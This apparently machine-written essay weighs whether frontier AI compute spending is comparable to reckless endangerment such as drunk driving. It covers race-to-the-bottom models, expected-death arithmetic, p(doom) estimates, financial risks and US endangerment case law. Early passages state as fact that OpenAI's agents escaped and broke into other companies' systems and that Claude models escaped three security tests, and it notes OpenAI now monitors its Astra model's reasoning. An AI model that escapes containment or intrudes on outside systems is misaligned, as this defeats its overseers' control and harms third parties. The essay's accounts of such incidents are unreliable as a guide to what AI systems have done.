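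The postponed release counts for more, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished product. But it acted after its agents had already got out. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework for this. A company under less pressure might have written the framework before starting the runs, or it might have made the same mistake, since small laboratories have accidents too.

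Anthropic had a similar experience. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Claude models escaped from three outside security tests because networks were badly configured, and that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Those engineers would otherwise have worked on products that help pay for the compute.

### Competition and the race for performance

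A developer that stops alone lets its rivals catch up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants all the leading developers to accept shared limits, but its proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus is further evidence of competitive pressure.

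*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team's ability is fixed at the start, so the model does not include spending. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds the purchase of compute, so its model is more useful for judging the effect of spending.

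Each developer in the model buys some compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). The results are:

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more compute. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The odds that the developer avoids a disaster are s, so an s of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% probability.

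A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so the probability that none occurs, σ, comes from multiplying together every developer's s ÷ (1 + s). The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a loss of d. A developer's expected payoff is:

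σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

Each developer chooses its purchases to make this as large as possible, given what the others do. Jensen and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

An example with invented numbers shows why developers can end up taking more risk than any of them wants. Two identical developers each put one unit of compute into performance and one into safety. Let α = β = 0.5, θ = B = d = 1 and A = 9. Each developer then has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and the chance that both do is 81%. Before paying for compute, each developer's expected payoff is (0.5 × 0.81) − 0.19 = 0.215.

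If a developer moved half of its performance compute to safety, its performance would fall by 29% and its own chance of avoiding a disaster would rise to 94%. The compute bill is the same in every case.

| | Probability of disaster | Payoff to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves compute to safety | 19% | 0.215 |
| Only one does | 15% | 0.196 for that developer, 0.341 for its rival |
| Both do | 12% | 0.325 |

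A developer gets a higher payoff by keeping its compute on performance, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep it there, and each gets a payoff of 0.215. If both had moved it, each would have got 0.325 and the risk of disaster would have been lower. OpenAI describes this situation when it asks for shared limits.

With these settings, every figure in the table would be the same if both developers had a hundredth of the compute, so the extra danger comes from the rivalry and not from the size of the budgets. Budget size does matter at other values of θ. If both developers use c times as much compute and divide it in the same way, each one's s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If compute becomes cheaper and both use ten times as much, the probability of disaster falls from 19% to 11% when θ is 0.5, stays at 19% when θ is 1, and rises to 30% when θ is 1.5.

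Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers can change how they divide their compute. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely when it is smaller. The effect of spending therefore depends on whether gains in performance make systems unsafe faster than safety work can make them safe.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it is above zero, because the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. But one delayed model is not enough to tell whether θ is above the dividing line. In some markets θ may be low or negative, because customers will not buy an unsafe product, however well it performs. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

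Jensen and colleagues' results for unequal developers bear on Anthropic's argument that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that the others can hardly compete, the probability of disaster can fall almost to zero, because the leader no longer needs to hurry and can do a great deal of safety work. A small advantage can instead raise that probability. When Jensen and colleagues gave cheaper compute to a developer that was only somewhat more cautious than its rival, the total risk often went up.

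Their findings also depend on why a developer is cautious. If it is cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, helping it is better than helping its rival, provided that the difference between them is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is cautious because it would suffer more from a disaster, it is often better to help the less cautious rival. The rival can then take fewer risks, and the cautious developer will not give up much safety to keep up. So Anthropic's argument depends on the company being much more cautious than its rivals, and on that caution coming from a belief that safety is hard to achieve.

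The model omits debt and regulators, and compute is its only input. Every developer knows the others' abilities, and all of them choose once, at the same time. No developer can enter or leave the race, so the model cannot represent a pause like OpenAI's, in which a company stops after an accident and asks its rivals to join it. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with compute according to a simple power law, for which they had little evidence, and they tested their claims by computer on many combinations of settings instead of proving them. They also assume a fixed prize. If a more capable AI system earned more money even without competitors, a dominant developer would have less reason to slow down.

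A single dominant developer would also bring dangers that the model leaves out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Their point is sound, though they have an obvious interest in making it.

### Compute for safety, and sites that inspectors can find

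Developers also need compute for safety work. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. Because competition rewards performance, a company forced to cut its compute budget might cut safety work first, which could leave the public less safe.

However, safety work is a poor defence of a developer's whole budget. A developer that doubled its compute and used all the new chips to improve performance could not justify the increase by pointing to its safety team.

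Large sites may also make oversight easier. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can detect compute more easily than data or algorithms, because big training runs need many specialised chips in one place. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and inspectors can visit ten such sites more easily than a thousand small ones. They would still have to find out what the chips were doing. This is a reason to concentrate a given amount of computing power in a few places, but not to buy more.

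### Debt, bailouts and the bubble

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was making the world's financial system more fragile. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry as a whole, including chip manufacturers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

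The Bank also estimates that the cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as existing debt, and that it measures the amount at stake, not losses.

The Bank of England is particularly worried about how the parties depend on one another, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing means that companies along the supply chain fund one another. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and also sells it computing capacity. Much of the borrowing is done through separate companies, such as the one that owns Meta's Hyperion site, and is backed by a technology company's lease or guarantee. If AI earned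 less than investors hoped, a cloud company might cut its orders, its suppliers' bonds would lose value, and funds that held them might have to sell other assets, including government debt. The losses could then spread to people who had never invested in AI.

If officials feared such a chain of losses, they might rescue a failing company. Lenders who expected a rescue would charge less interest, and the company could borrow more. The Bank's warning does not show that any AI company has become too costly to let fail. Shares on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November, but the Bank found limited effects on other markets.

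Financial harm of this kind is serious, but it does not establish that AI systems are physically dangerous. Reckless mortgage lending caused a worldwide crisis in 2008 without making the houses physically less safe. The Bank of England separates the two subjects, treating the financing of AI as one source of instability and the difficulty of controlling AI agents as a source of cyberattacks and breakdowns. By contrast, the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists an earlier warning from the Bank about borrowing and share prices alongside harms from AI systems themselves.

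Debt could still contribute to physical danger indirectly, because a government might hesitate to shut down a dangerous model for fear of causing a market crash. This is plausible, but the Bank reports no such case. A crash might even reduce the danger by cutting off the money for large training runs. But if the owners of the chips went bankrupt, other developers could buy the chips cheaply. Whether that made a disaster more likely would depend on θ, as with any fall in the price of compute.

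Sceptics who call the boom a bubble see waste as its main harm, a view close to that of Schneier and Sanders. They have a good argument against treating the size of the investment as proof that the technology is powerful, because investors have often been wrong. But the argument offers less reassurance about safety, since a company can lose money on a dangerous product. The evidence that models can do longer and harder tasks comes from tests, not share prices. OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' systems, which was dangerous regardless of whether OpenAI ever makes a profit.

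If the sceptics are right that revenue will disappoint, the argument from commitments also becomes stronger. Low revenue would bring a heavily committed developer close to insolvency, when it would be most tempted to rush a model to market.

### Political influence

A company that spends on this scale can afford lobbyists and campaign donations, and it brings construction jobs and tax revenue to the places where it builds. The resulting political influence adds to the danger only if the company uses it to weaken or delay rules that would have made people safer. OpenAI has used its influence both for and against such rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models. The governor vetoed the bill.

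By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for four more California bills, on topics such as outside safety assessors and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also conceded that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

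Lehane wants the national safety rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. These rules would bind OpenAI but not its smaller competitors, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants regulation in order to burden them. But OpenAI may not get what it asks for, and it gives up little by supporting a bill in general. A better test will be whether it still supports regulation when Congress considers a specific rule that would stop it from training or selling a model.

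Political influence is also cheap compared with chips. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. $100 million is about 0.014% of what the four largest technology companies expect to spend on long-lasting equipment in 2026. A company with a much smaller compute budget could pay for the same campaign, so limiting compute would do little to reduce this kind of influence.

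The Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth. A government that relies on that growth has a reason to avoid rules that would slow data centre construction, even without lobbying. That reason would be weaker if AI developers spent less.

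## Comparing the risks: numbers, consent and benefit

Comparing a compute budget with drunk driving requires a scale that fits both. The usual candidate is expected deaths, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. On this scale, a one in ten chance of killing twenty people counts the same as the certainty of killing two.

### One drunk drive and one AI programme

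In 2020, 11,727 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the usual legal limit for alcohol, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that adults drove drunk about 125 million times that year. So:

11,727 deaths ÷ 125,000,000 drives ≈ 0.000094 deaths per drive

That is about one death for every 10,700 drunk-driving trips. Both numbers behind this estimate are rough. NHTSA counts every death in a crash that involved a drunk driver, including deaths that would have happened if everyone had been sober. The CDC asks people how often in the past month they drove after "perhaps too much to drink" and multiplies the answers by twelve, but some people forget or lie.

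In 2024, 61% of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes were the drunk drivers themselves, 12% were their passengers, and 27% were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. If the shares were similar in 2020, a drunk drive has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing someone outside the driver's own vehicle.

An AI system that killed everyone would cause about eight billion deaths. A programme to build systems that could do this therefore has an enormous expected death toll, even if the probability of disaster is small.

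| Probability that the programme kills everyone | Expected deaths | Drunk drives with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 8.5 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 850 billion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 85 billion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 85 million |

The programme is equal to a single drunk drive when:

p × 8,000,000,000 = 0.000094, so p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is about one chance in 85 trillion. No one could show that a large project is that unlikely to end the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that leads to a global catastrophe. His example is the wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 that helped start the First World War.

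A project can also fail the test without endangering the world. In 2024 there were about 1.2 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles of driving, drunk or sober. About 7,900 miles of ordinary driving thus carries the same expected deaths as one drunk drive. A thousand builders who each live ten miles from a construction site would together drive 10,000 miles to work on the first morning. Building a children's hospital could therefore fail the test just as building a data centre could, so expected deaths alone cannot show that a company's spending resembles a crime.

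Comparing one drive with a whole industry is also lopsided. At the 2024 rate, ten years of drunk driving in the United States would kill about 119,000 people. AI development would cause as many expected deaths if its chance of killing everyone over the decade were about 1 in 67,000. Hospitals pass this version of the test easily. But it compares a handful of companies with millions of drivers, so even if it shows that AI is a bigger social problem than drunk driving, it doesn't show that any company behaves like a drunk driver.

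The expected deaths from a developer's spending are eight billion multiplied by the amount the spending adds to the risk. A drunk who takes a taxi home removes nearly all of the danger, but a developer that cancels its chip order may leave most of it in place, because rivals can buy the chips. Suppose the total risk is 10% and one developer's budget accounts for a hundredth of it. The budget then adds 0.1 percentage points, or eight million expected deaths, which is still horrifying. But if Anthropic is right that a careful developer makes everyone safer, that developer's spending reduces expected deaths.

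### What the stated probabilities refer to

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not define "badly" or set a date. A permanent dictatorship might qualify, even if nobody died. Others have since made his answer more specific. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), for instance, restates it as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei never predicted the two billion deaths that result from multiplying his 25% by eight billion people.

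Hubinger was more specific, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, which he called a personal view. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague at Anthropic who resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, which adds that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning ensuring that systems far more intelligent than people pursue the goals people intend. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risks low. His estimate covers AI from every developer over ten years, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models or its spending.

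Such figures are common among prominent people in AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites a range of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, gave no number, but he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment, and he thinks most people could then die.

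Forecasting specialists have reported much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as one in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The typical expert in that study gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. AI has improved quickly in 2026, so the 1% figure may be more relevant.

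The institute has also asked AI models for forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the models put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks fears of extinction are absurd. He does not expect machines to try to take over the world any time soon. Even if they did, and were more intelligent than people, he says no one has given a convincing account of how they would kill every human being. This is a good objection to Hubinger's figure, because some people could survive even a terrible war or plague. It is weaker against the lower estimates, which concern the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

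### Evidence or opinion?

In a September 2026 article headlined "vibes masquerading as science", Wright (2026) advised readers to be sceptical of p(doom) numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, explains that when the head of a safety team says 10%, most people assume the number is an expert estimate, like an engineer's figure for the strength of a bridge. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Even Hinton says that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

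Harford adds that forecasters normally prove themselves by predicting a measurable event by a set deadline and waiting to see if it happens. No one could check a forecast of extinction that way if it came true. The institute's AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people. Their record on those may indicate how far to trust their forecasts of larger ones, but it will take years to build.

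According to Axios, people inside the laboratories can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. On that reading, the speaker means that catastrophe cannot be ruled out. That still gives developers a reason for caution, but using the 10% in a calculation as if someone had measured it gives a false impression of precision.

The critics are right that these numbers are poor evidence about the future. The numbers are better evidence of what the speakers believe, and the comparison with reckless individuals depends partly on those beliefs. Even Marcus thinks people at some of the companies sincerely hold these views. Whether the risk they believe in counts as substantial in law is a separate question.

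### The taxi and the revolver

Häggström's case against the developers starts with an ordinary journey:

1. A taxi driver offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.
2. A sane passenger refuses, because the possible loss is so much greater than the gain.
3. Releasing a very powerful AI model is similar. The hoped-for benefit is real, but the possible harm is many orders of magnitude larger.
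4. The cases differ in three ways. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from AI. The stakes are far higher. And the driver asks the passengers first, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a release might kill.
5. All three differences are reasons for more restraint.
6. So Altman has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. An unknown probability might be much lower than 1%, so ignorance alone does not favour restraint. Häggström fills this gap by arguing that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He says their current tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might hide what it can do.

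Higher stakes also make the possible benefits larger. About 60 million people die every year, and AI might help medicine save many of them. Nothing in the taxi corresponds to this. On the other hand, a passenger who waits for the bridge to close still gets across. If slower development would bring the same medicines later, the cost of caution is only the lives lost during the delay. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths. A year's delay would then cost six million lives, and it would be worth that price if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points:

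6,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075

Someone who puts the risk at 10% may easily believe that a year of safety work would reduce it by enough, but someone who puts it at 0.05% cannot, because even eliminating it would not be enough. The argument therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether waiting would reduce it, which depends on what competitors do in the meantime.

Häggström was writing about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence that the risk was low, since a driver who takes a 1% risk survives 99 times out of 100. His argument is also about releasing a model, and a company that orders chips still has many decisions to make before it releases one.

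Some people would accept a substantial risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would tolerate in exchange for advanced AI. He set his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help to avert them. Häggström declines to name a figure, but he thinks that the actual risk is well into double digits and far too high. He also warns against applying the limit to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases:

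1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

Russell compares AI development to Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing, which is within the 10–25% range that people often attribute to Amodei. The comparison fits in two other ways, since most of the people in danger never agreed to play and nobody can undo the shot. It fits the benefits badly, because winning at Russian roulette gives the players nothing they did not already have, while AI is already useful to many people.

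A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developer's staff, much as a drunk-driving crash is most likely to kill the drunk driver. Sharing the danger makes the staff less likely to be indifferent to it, but it doesn't give them the right to take the risk on behalf of everyone else.

### Consent, benefits and second chances

No one can refuse to live in a world with advanced AI the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström concedes that the medical idea of informed consent does not carry over easily to large engineering projects. If each person had a veto, someone would block every dam and railway. If a majority decides, the minority has not consented, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the term "informed consent" is then inappropriate. Häggström's alternative is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand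 it, but in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

Road users accept some danger from sober drivers, but their legislatures have explicitly banned drunk driving. Voters have made no comparable decision about how much risk of extinction a company may impose. This weakens the analogy with individual crime, because a developer can say that it has broken no rule, but some of the analogy remains, since critics can object that nobody gave the developer permission.

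Everyone would suffer from extinction, but the benefits of AI will be uneven. Shareholders and heavy users stand to gain the most, and Axios reported that Anthropic's own data in 2025 suggested wealthier countries would gain more than poorer ones. Even so, these benefits are spread much more widely than those of drunk driving, which saves the driver a taxi fare without benefiting the strangers it endangers.

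In an earlier paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. This finding is about the risks people would choose for themselves, so it doesn't give anyone else the authority to make that decision.

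The greatest difference is that nobody can learn from an extinction, whereas the police can take away a driver's licence after a fatal crash and engineers can redesign other reactors after an accident. The closest precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945. Before it, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely but, as Häggström recounts, still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The project went ahead, and scientists now know that ignition was impossible. AI developers are in a worse position because they have no equivalent physical theory for calculating the risk.

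### The risks that society tolerates

Axios published a thought experiment in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. No regulator would allow such an aircraft to fly. Makers of large airliners must show that any failure that would destroy the plane is likely to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. They can show this because they test the parts and have decades of accident records. AI developers have no similar tests or records for estimating the risk of extinction.

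Nuclear power is a closer comparison than aviation, because passengers choose to fly but people who live near a reactor may have had no say in it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He chose it to match the risks people accept in daily life, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025).

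Here the choice of estimate does matter. A 10% risk of extinction within a decade gives each person about a 1% chance of dying every year, a hundred times Starr's limit. The experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. If it killed a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be 0.03%, or about 0.6 in 10,000 a year over five years, which is just within the limit. If it killed everyone, the risk would be six times the limit.

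Passing this test would not settle the matter, because a limit on each person's risk treats 10,000 separate deaths the same as one disaster that kills 10,000 people. Starr distinguished the two, and Khlaaf and Myers West explain that democratic governments have traditionally considered both when setting safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more concerned with who sets the limit. Starr thinks technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the decision to others. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of taking over that decision, and of using talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards than nuclear engineers had to meet during the Cold War. They regard extinction as speculative, so their complaint does not depend on anyone's estimate of its probability.

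### How much is a lower risk worth?

Economists can include the benefits of spending by asking how much people should pay to reduce a danger. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

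Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this reasoning. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger arrives once, at the end of a fixed period, and each additional dollar of prevention does less than the one before. The main inputs are:

- a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything on prevention
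- ten years until the danger arrives
- half of the risk being removable at any price
- half of that removable part disappearing if society spends a full year's output on it
- a life worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption
- no value at all on future generations

With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

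Most of the inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third of them. By an approximation in the paper, spending nothing is best when:

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake < 1

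Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate. The last term is the expected value of the lives that prevention could save, measured in years of output. The main inputs give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so prevention is worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, the result is 0.3, so the best policy is to spend nothing.

The weakest input is how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, which nobody knows. The value of a life is also uncertain at this scale. Economists infer it mainly from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and that estimate may not apply to a risk everyone faces together.

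For the United States, 8.1% of output is roughly $2.3 trillion a year, about three times what the four largest technology companies expect to spend on all their data centres and equipment in 2026. But Jones assumes AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. His results support the claim that society spends too little on safety, but they don't show that developers spend too much on compute.

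## Endangerment: punishing a person for risk alone

Unlike an economist weighing a risk, a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. For most serious crimes, it looks for harm that the defendant caused or intended. Reckless endangerment is an exception because a person can commit it without hurting anyone or wanting to. It is therefore the closest existing match for the accusation that AI developers gamble with other people's lives.

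### What the offence requires

Criminal law in the United States differs from state to state, but more than thirty states revised their codes under the influence of the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a set of model statutes that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. Section 2.02(2)(c) defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew.

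Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a crime to create danger in this state of mind. A Pennsylvania statute in the same form, the General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*, covers reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* (2014), is narrower because the conduct must create a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Both state offences are misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime.

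Several neighbouring offences are easy to confuse with endangerment:

| Offence | The defendant's state of mind | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | Knew of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and ignored it | Conduct that puts someone in danger |
| Reckless manslaughter | The same | Someone dies |
| Criminally negligent homicide | Should have noticed such a risk but did not | Someone dies |
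| Attempted murder | Usually, intended to kill | A substantial step towards the killing |

Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the danger, so a defendant who sincerely failed to see it is not reckless, even if the failure was foolish. A developer that hopes its systems will never hurt anyone is not attempting murder, but that hope is not a defence to endangerment.

### How likely the harm must be

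In February 1945, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 17-year-old James Malone suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his friend William Long, who was 13. Malone held a five-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull and killed Long. Malone testified that he had put the bullet in the chamber next to the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off.

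The jury accepted that Malone had not meant to kill his friend but convicted him of second-degree murder, and he was sentenced to five to ten years. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). The judges considered death "at least sixty per cent certain", which is the chance that three pulls of the trigger would fire the gun if the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the five chambers. They found malice because he had deliberately committed an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard" of its likely effects on others.

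If the gun had not fired, pulling the trigger three times would be a misdemeanour under Pennsylvania's current endangerment law. The boy's death made the crime murder, although Malone's behaviour and state of mind would have been the same either way.

The risk can be much lower than in Malone's case. Nathan Hall, a ski-lift operator and former racer, lost control while skiing at Vail in 1997, hit another skier, Allen Cobb, and killed him. A county court dismissed a charge of reckless manslaughter, and a district court agreed because Hall's skiing was less than 50% likely to kill anyone. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision in *People v. Hall* (2000) and sent him to trial. The court said a risk can be substantial even when its probability is "well below fifty percent", if the possible harm is serious enough. It gave the example of pointing a six-chamber revolver loaded with one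 bullet at someone's head and pulling the trigger once.

The judges also explained when a large risk is justified. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it, but could not justify the same operation on a healthy person.

*Hall* matters just as much for AI because the judges also held that a court must look at exactly what the defendant did, since a general description can hide the danger. Driving a truck is ordinary, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway may be reckless. Installing a heater is also ordinary, but in an earlier case a Connecticut court found a substantial risk of a deadly fire where an installer had connected a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and left out a part that should have secured the connection.

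The jury convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, which does not require awareness of the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, he was sentenced to 90 days in jail and three years' probation and had to pay Cobb's family $18,000. He argued on appeal that the jurors should have been allowed to consider reckless endangerment, a lesser charge, but the court rejected this argument because he admitted that his skiing had caused a death.

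### Why drunk driving is a crime of its own

Prosecutors in drunk-driving cases do not usually have to prove that the driver endangered anybody. On many trips, a drunk driver passes nobody at close range, so a prosecutor who had to identify a person in danger would often lose.

The Colorado Supreme Court considered such a case in *People v. Griego* (2018). Police had arrested Isidore Griego for drunk driving seven times between 1991 and 2001. In 2005 an officer saw him weave across the centre line at night, drive through a ditch and run a red light. An oncoming driver pulled over at least 100 feet away. Ten months later another officer found Griego asleep at the wheel at an intersection, with the engine running, the car in gear and nobody nearby.

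Prosecutors wanted a heavier punishment than drunk driving carried, so they charged Griego with attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted assault. A jury convicted him, and the trial judge imposed a four-year sentence, but the state's highest court agreed with an appeals court that the convictions could not stand. The majority held that these charges required him to have put an actual, identifiable person in danger, and that a risk to the public at large was not enough. Without such a requirement, prosecutors could win felony convictions against almost any speeding or distracted driver.

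Justice Coats argued in dissent that a person who knowingly drives drunk on busy roads takes the same risk whether or not somebody crosses his path. This is a good moral argument, and it applies to AI too, since a developer that trains a dangerous system without causing harm may have been lucky. The majority was more worried about how far a rule based on general risk would extend.

A drunk-driving statute avoids that problem because legislators have defined the forbidden conduct in advance. Police can measure alcohol with a breath or blood test, drivers can know the limit before they set out, and an officer can stop a car before it hits anyone. But the law also punishes some drivers who endangered nobody. No American statute makes it a crime to buy more than a set amount of compute. The comparison with drunk driving is therefore a stronger argument for passing a new law than for prosecuting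 a developer under an existing one.

### The elements applied to frontier AI

Because *Hall* rules out vague descriptions, a prosecutor would have to charge particular conduct, such as paying for compute, training a model or releasing it, and not just "building dangerous AI". The defendant could be an executive or, under separate rules on corporate crime, the company.

Signing a contract, starting a training run and releasing a model are all voluntary acts, but endangerment also requires that the act create the danger. A court could perhaps stretch Pennsylvania's words "may place" to cover a purchase, because the chips may one day run a dangerous system. New York's "substantial risk" leaves less room for that reading. Ordering a data centre puts nobody in more immediate danger than before, and the company may never use the chips to build anything dangerous. Training, however, produces a system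 that could escape while its developers are still testing it, and release puts that system in the hands of people who might misuse it.

Whether the risk of death is substantial depends partly on how many things still have to go wrong. Suppose a company that buys chips has a 50% chance of using them to train a system capable of mass killing, its safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, and a failure has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the company pays for the chips, the risk is:

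0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Once the developer starts to train such a system, the risk doubles to 1 in 1,000. If it starts training even though it knows that the safeguards do not work, the risk is ten times higher still, at 1 in 100. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a prosecutor would do better to look at the safeguards than at the purchase.

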